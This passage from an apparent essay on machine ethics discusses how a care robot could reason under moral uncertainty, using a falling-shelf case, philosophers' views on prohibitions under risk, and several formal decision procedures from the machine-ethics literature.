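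Acting on the more likely reading has a different fault, which is that it ignores how bad the result would be if that reading were wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor can treat a minor skin complaint with drug A, which will relieve it but not cure it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but she can't tell which. She should prescribe A, even though it is certain not to be the best drug. If B were slightly more likely than C to be the cure, a doctor who acted on the more likely hypothesis would prescribe B, despite the nearly even chance that it would kill the patient.

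The robot could face the same choice if it could also put its own arm in the shelf's path, with a 50% chance of saving the child and no harm to the man. This option is worth 5 on either reading. A robot that assumes the clearing reading will shove instead, because the shove is then worth 6. It therefore accepts a 30% chance of using the man as a shield for one extra point.

The rule also depends on how finely the robot divides the possibilities. Suppose it gives clearing a probability of 0.4 and splits the alternative into two readings, one where the shelf lands on the man's back and one where it lands on his legs, each with a probability of 0.3. Clearing is then the most likely reading, even though there is a 60% chance that his body is the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same objection to following whichever moral theory seems most probable.

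### Prohibitions under risk

Philosophers also disagree about how an absolute prohibition should apply when an agent isn't sure whether an act would break it. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that every answer has a serious problem. If the prohibition applies whenever there is any chance of a violation, it rules out nearly everything, because almost any act has some chance of breaking a forgotten promise or killing someone. If it applies only when a violation is certain, it hardly ever applies. If it applies above some probability threshold in between, it is hard to justify choosing 10% over 9% or 11%.

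A limit also treats repeated small risks inconsistently. Jackson and Michael Smith imagine two skiers who are each about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people. A marksman can stop each skier only by shooting him. The marksman's moral theory permits killing deliberate attackers but never people who are a threat by accident. Suppose each skier has an 8% chance of being innocent and the limit is 10%. The limit permits each shot when judged separately, but not both together, because the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.92², or about 15%.

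The same problem would arise for care robots. If each of 100 shoves has a 5% chance of using someone as a means, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one does so is over 99%. A policy of making all 100 shoves would therefore far exceed the limit, even though each shove is within it.

One reply is to apply the limit to each potential victim separately, so that the marksman may shoot both skiers because neither faces too high a risk of being wronged. Huemer objects with the case of a soldier who can end a just war in several ways, including shooting a man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant, and having a computer destroy one of ten cities at random, killing a million innocent people. Each inhabitant's risk is 10%, so a limit of 10% per person permits destroying the city but not shooting the man. The reply also doesn't help when the risks fall on the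 same person, as they might if the man by the shelf lives with the robot.

Another reply is to consider the whole sequence of acts together, so that the marksman may shoot one skier but not both. Huemer objects that a jury's standard of proof would then depend on how many people its members had convicted in earlier trials. Similarly, an older robot might have to refuse a shove because of its past shoves, while a new robot would be allowed to make it.

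Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, would judge each choice separately and deny that the series has its own risk to compare with the limit. The marksman may then shoot both skiers, even with one bullet if shooting them separately was also possible. But if the only options are to hit both with one bullet or to hit neither, there is just one choice, and its risk is over the limit. Tarsney admits this result is very counterintuitive.

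Tarsney also gives a reason for choosing a particular limit. Suppose you have a ticket to a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Keeping a promise counts as better than any pleasure, and breaking one as worse than any loss. If you made no promise, the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. If the chance that you promised is 50%, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach any level of value, and more likely to reach some levels. Painting then *stochastically dominates* the game, and Tarsney argues that it is never rational to choose a dominated option. If the chance falls to 49%, painting no longer dominates, because the game has a 51% chance of being worth at least 20 and painting has only a 49% chance.

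That gives a limit of 50% in the simplest cases. With only two readings, this is almost the same as acting on the more likely one, so it wouldn't rule out the shove. It would also let a judge punish a defendant who had a 49% chance of being innocent. Tarsney therefore treats it as a minimum standard that other arguments could make stricter.

Weighing handles repeated risks consistently, because the weights add up. If W is 30, each shove with a 5% risk counts for 1.5, and a hundred of them count for 150, which is weighed against a hundred benefits. Huemer recommends this approach. In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao also looks at whole series of decisions to defend maximising expected value, and argues that all but the most risk-averse agents would prefer to follow that policy throughout.

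Weighing can even preserve an absolute ban if the value of benefits is capped. In the encyclopedia's example, saving lives can never be worth more than 100 in total, while killing an innocent person has a value of -1,000. No number of lives saved then justifies a certain killing, but enough of them can justify a risk of killing of up to 10%. But once the total is close to the cap, saving more people adds almost no value. Some philosophers also reject weighing because they think recklessness is wrong in itself, even when nobody gets hurt. The value of an outcome would then depend on how likely the other outcomes were, which standard expected utility theory doesn't allow.

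### Whether double effect avoids the problem

Huemer argues that double effect still has to deal with doubt about the victims, even though it concerns intentions. A pilot who doesn't know whether a bomb will kill civilians may be certain of not intending to kill them. But a terror bomber could claim not to have intended to harm *innocent* people, since the plan would have worked just as well if everyone in the city had been a soldier. To reject this defence, the doctrine's supporters have to say that it is enough for the bomber to have good reason to believe the victims innocent, and then specify how good that reason must be. The care robot would have the same difficulty if the man might have tipped the shelf on purpose.

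The robot's intention can depend on the probabilities. Suppose the man's body couldn't stop the shelf. The shove would then save the child only on the clearing reading, and would be worth 0.7 × 10 − 4 = 3. The robot would still have a reason to shove, so it isn't relying on his body. If the clearing reading had a probability of only 0.3, the shove would be worth 0.3 × 10 − 4 = −1, and it would make sense only if the robot was counting on the man's body to block the shelf.

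One could therefore argue that the robot in the original case meets the doctrine's second condition, on intention. But there is still a 30% chance that it violates the third, because the man being struck may be what saves the child.

### Formal proposals

*Strength Factors*, one of several proposals in machine ethics for reasoning under uncertainty, grades beliefs instead of giving each a probability. It uses five levels, from weakest to strongest: "acceptable", "some presumption in favor", "beyond reasonable doubt", "evident" and "certain". The levels depend on which beliefs are more reasonable than others. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord compare beliefs by probability where they can, and otherwise by how easily the agent can prove them or how much else it would have to change to accept them. A conclusion is only as strong as its weakest premise, and by default the agent can't combine premises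 more than two levels apart.

They applied this to two puzzles, neither of which involves double effect. In one, an agent knows that some ticket will win a trillion-ticket lottery, but also believes of each ticket that it will lose. The first belief is at level 5 and the others are at level 2, so the agent can't combine them into a contradiction. In the other, a detective knows that the owner of a gun committed a murder and that Alice owned it earlier. The detective has some presumption that Alice did it, because suspecting Bob requires the extra assumption that the gun changed hands.

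The notation allows graded beliefs about causal links, such as a level 2 belief that the shove will clear the way, though neither puzzle includes one. By default, whatever the robot perceives counts as certain, so in the shelf case "the shelf is tipping" would be at level 5. That is three levels above the causal belief, too far for the robot to use the two together. The levels are also coarse. In the lottery puzzle, the belief that a ticket will lose has odds of a trillion to one and is at level 2, and a 70% belief in the clearing reading would also be at level 2.

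*Epistemic reasoning for machine ethics with situation calculus* (Pagnucco, Rajaratnam and colleagues, 2021) uses a logic that represents a situation by the actions that led to it. An agent knows something if it is true in every situation the agent considers possible. In the paper's driving example, a car can't stop in time for a pedestrian ahead. It could swerve into a side road, but doesn't know that two people are crossing there. Before choosing, it can also look left, which rules out some of the situations it had considered possible.

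Here the agent is uncertain about facts, while the programmer writes the rules for what each action does. The programmer could represent both readings of the shelf case by including the man's landing place as an unknown fact. But the possible situations have no probabilities, so the agent couldn't distinguish a 30% chance of a harmful means from a 1% chance. In a later paper, Limarga, Song and colleagues from the same group formalised several ethical principles in this logic to check whether plans are permissible.

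*Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) turns a procedure by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson into a program. The program evaluates each act in hindsight from each of its possible outcomes. An outcome counts against the act if another act could have led to something better and, at the time of the choice, had better odds of doing so. Someone who gives up an apple for a coin toss that might win a holiday has nothing to regret after losing, because the gamble was a good one. The program picks the act most likely to lead to an outcome that doesn't count against it.

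Kolker and colleagues tested their program on a library system that could recommend a book to a student by using other students' borrowing records. The student has a 54% chance of passing a test with the recommendation and a 30% chance without it, but if the system recommends the book, there is a 5% chance that the other students find out. If passing is worth 1 and being found out is worth -1, the program recommends the book. If being found out is worth -5, the expected value of recommending it falls to 0.29, just below the 0.3 for not recommending it, so the program doesn't. It also doesn't recommend the book if a user marks the misuse of data as forbidden. Kolker and colleagues suggest that double effect could justify forbidding it, because the misuse is a means to the student's passing. A person therefore decides what the means is before the program starts, and only the outcomes are uncertain.

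A user could enter the two readings of the shelf case as possible outcomes of the shove and mark the blocking one as forbidden. Standing still leads to a worse result than shoving and has worse odds, so it keeps none of its probability. The shove keeps the 70% assigned to the clearing reading, so the robot shoves. But it would also shove if the clearing reading had a probability of only 5%, because standing still would still have zero.

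The planning version, *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025), covers sequences of actions and lets users rank moral theories or leave them equal. Users must supply the probability of each result of an action, and the planner treats these probabilities as known. In the test case, Hal has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla, who may need it herself. The planner had Hal steal the insulin when the two lives ranked equally, but wait at home when Carla's life ranked first, because then no risk to her was acceptable.

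Ranking has the same effect in the shelf case. If the ban on harmful means ranks equally with the child's welfare, the robot shoves unless the blocking reading is certain. If the ban ranks first, the robot stands still however unlikely that reading is. Ranking therefore allows only the two extremes that Huemer criticised.

### Looking, asking and holding back

The robot might do better to find out more before it decides. Suppose one more look would reveal which reading is correct, but would delay the shove and reduce the chance of saving the child to *q*. If the robot then shoves only when the clearing reading is correct, looking is worth 0.7 × (10*q* − 4). With W at 30, shoving at once is worth 6 − 9 = −3 and standing still is worth 0, so the robot should look if *q* is above 40%. With W at 15, shoving at once is worth 1.5, so the robot should look only if *q* is above about 61%.

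In the transcript of the shelf case, the robot has 0.4 seconds between the shelf starting to tip and the last moment for the shove. A camera taking 30 pictures a second would take about 12 in that time. The planner in the insulin case took between 52 and 77 milliseconds on a 2020 laptop, which would fit within that limit. However, that problem had only 286 combinations of state and time, somebody had already written its description, and Kolker and colleagues expect the time to grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The 2017 double-effect program took about a second on the trolley cases, which would be too slow for the shelf case.

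Holding back takes no time, but the child gets hit. It is a reasonable default when the harm from waiting is small or the robot can still act later. It is a poor general rule, because a robot with worse perception will be in doubt more often and so help fewer people.

A spoken question and its answer take at least a second or two, so the robot can't ask for the man's consent while the shelf is falling. Beforehand, it could ask the people it lives with whether they would accept being pushed, or even used as a shield, to save a child, and it could weigh the shelf and test its own grip. If it learned that it couldn't hold the shelf, it would know in advance that the clearing reading was false.
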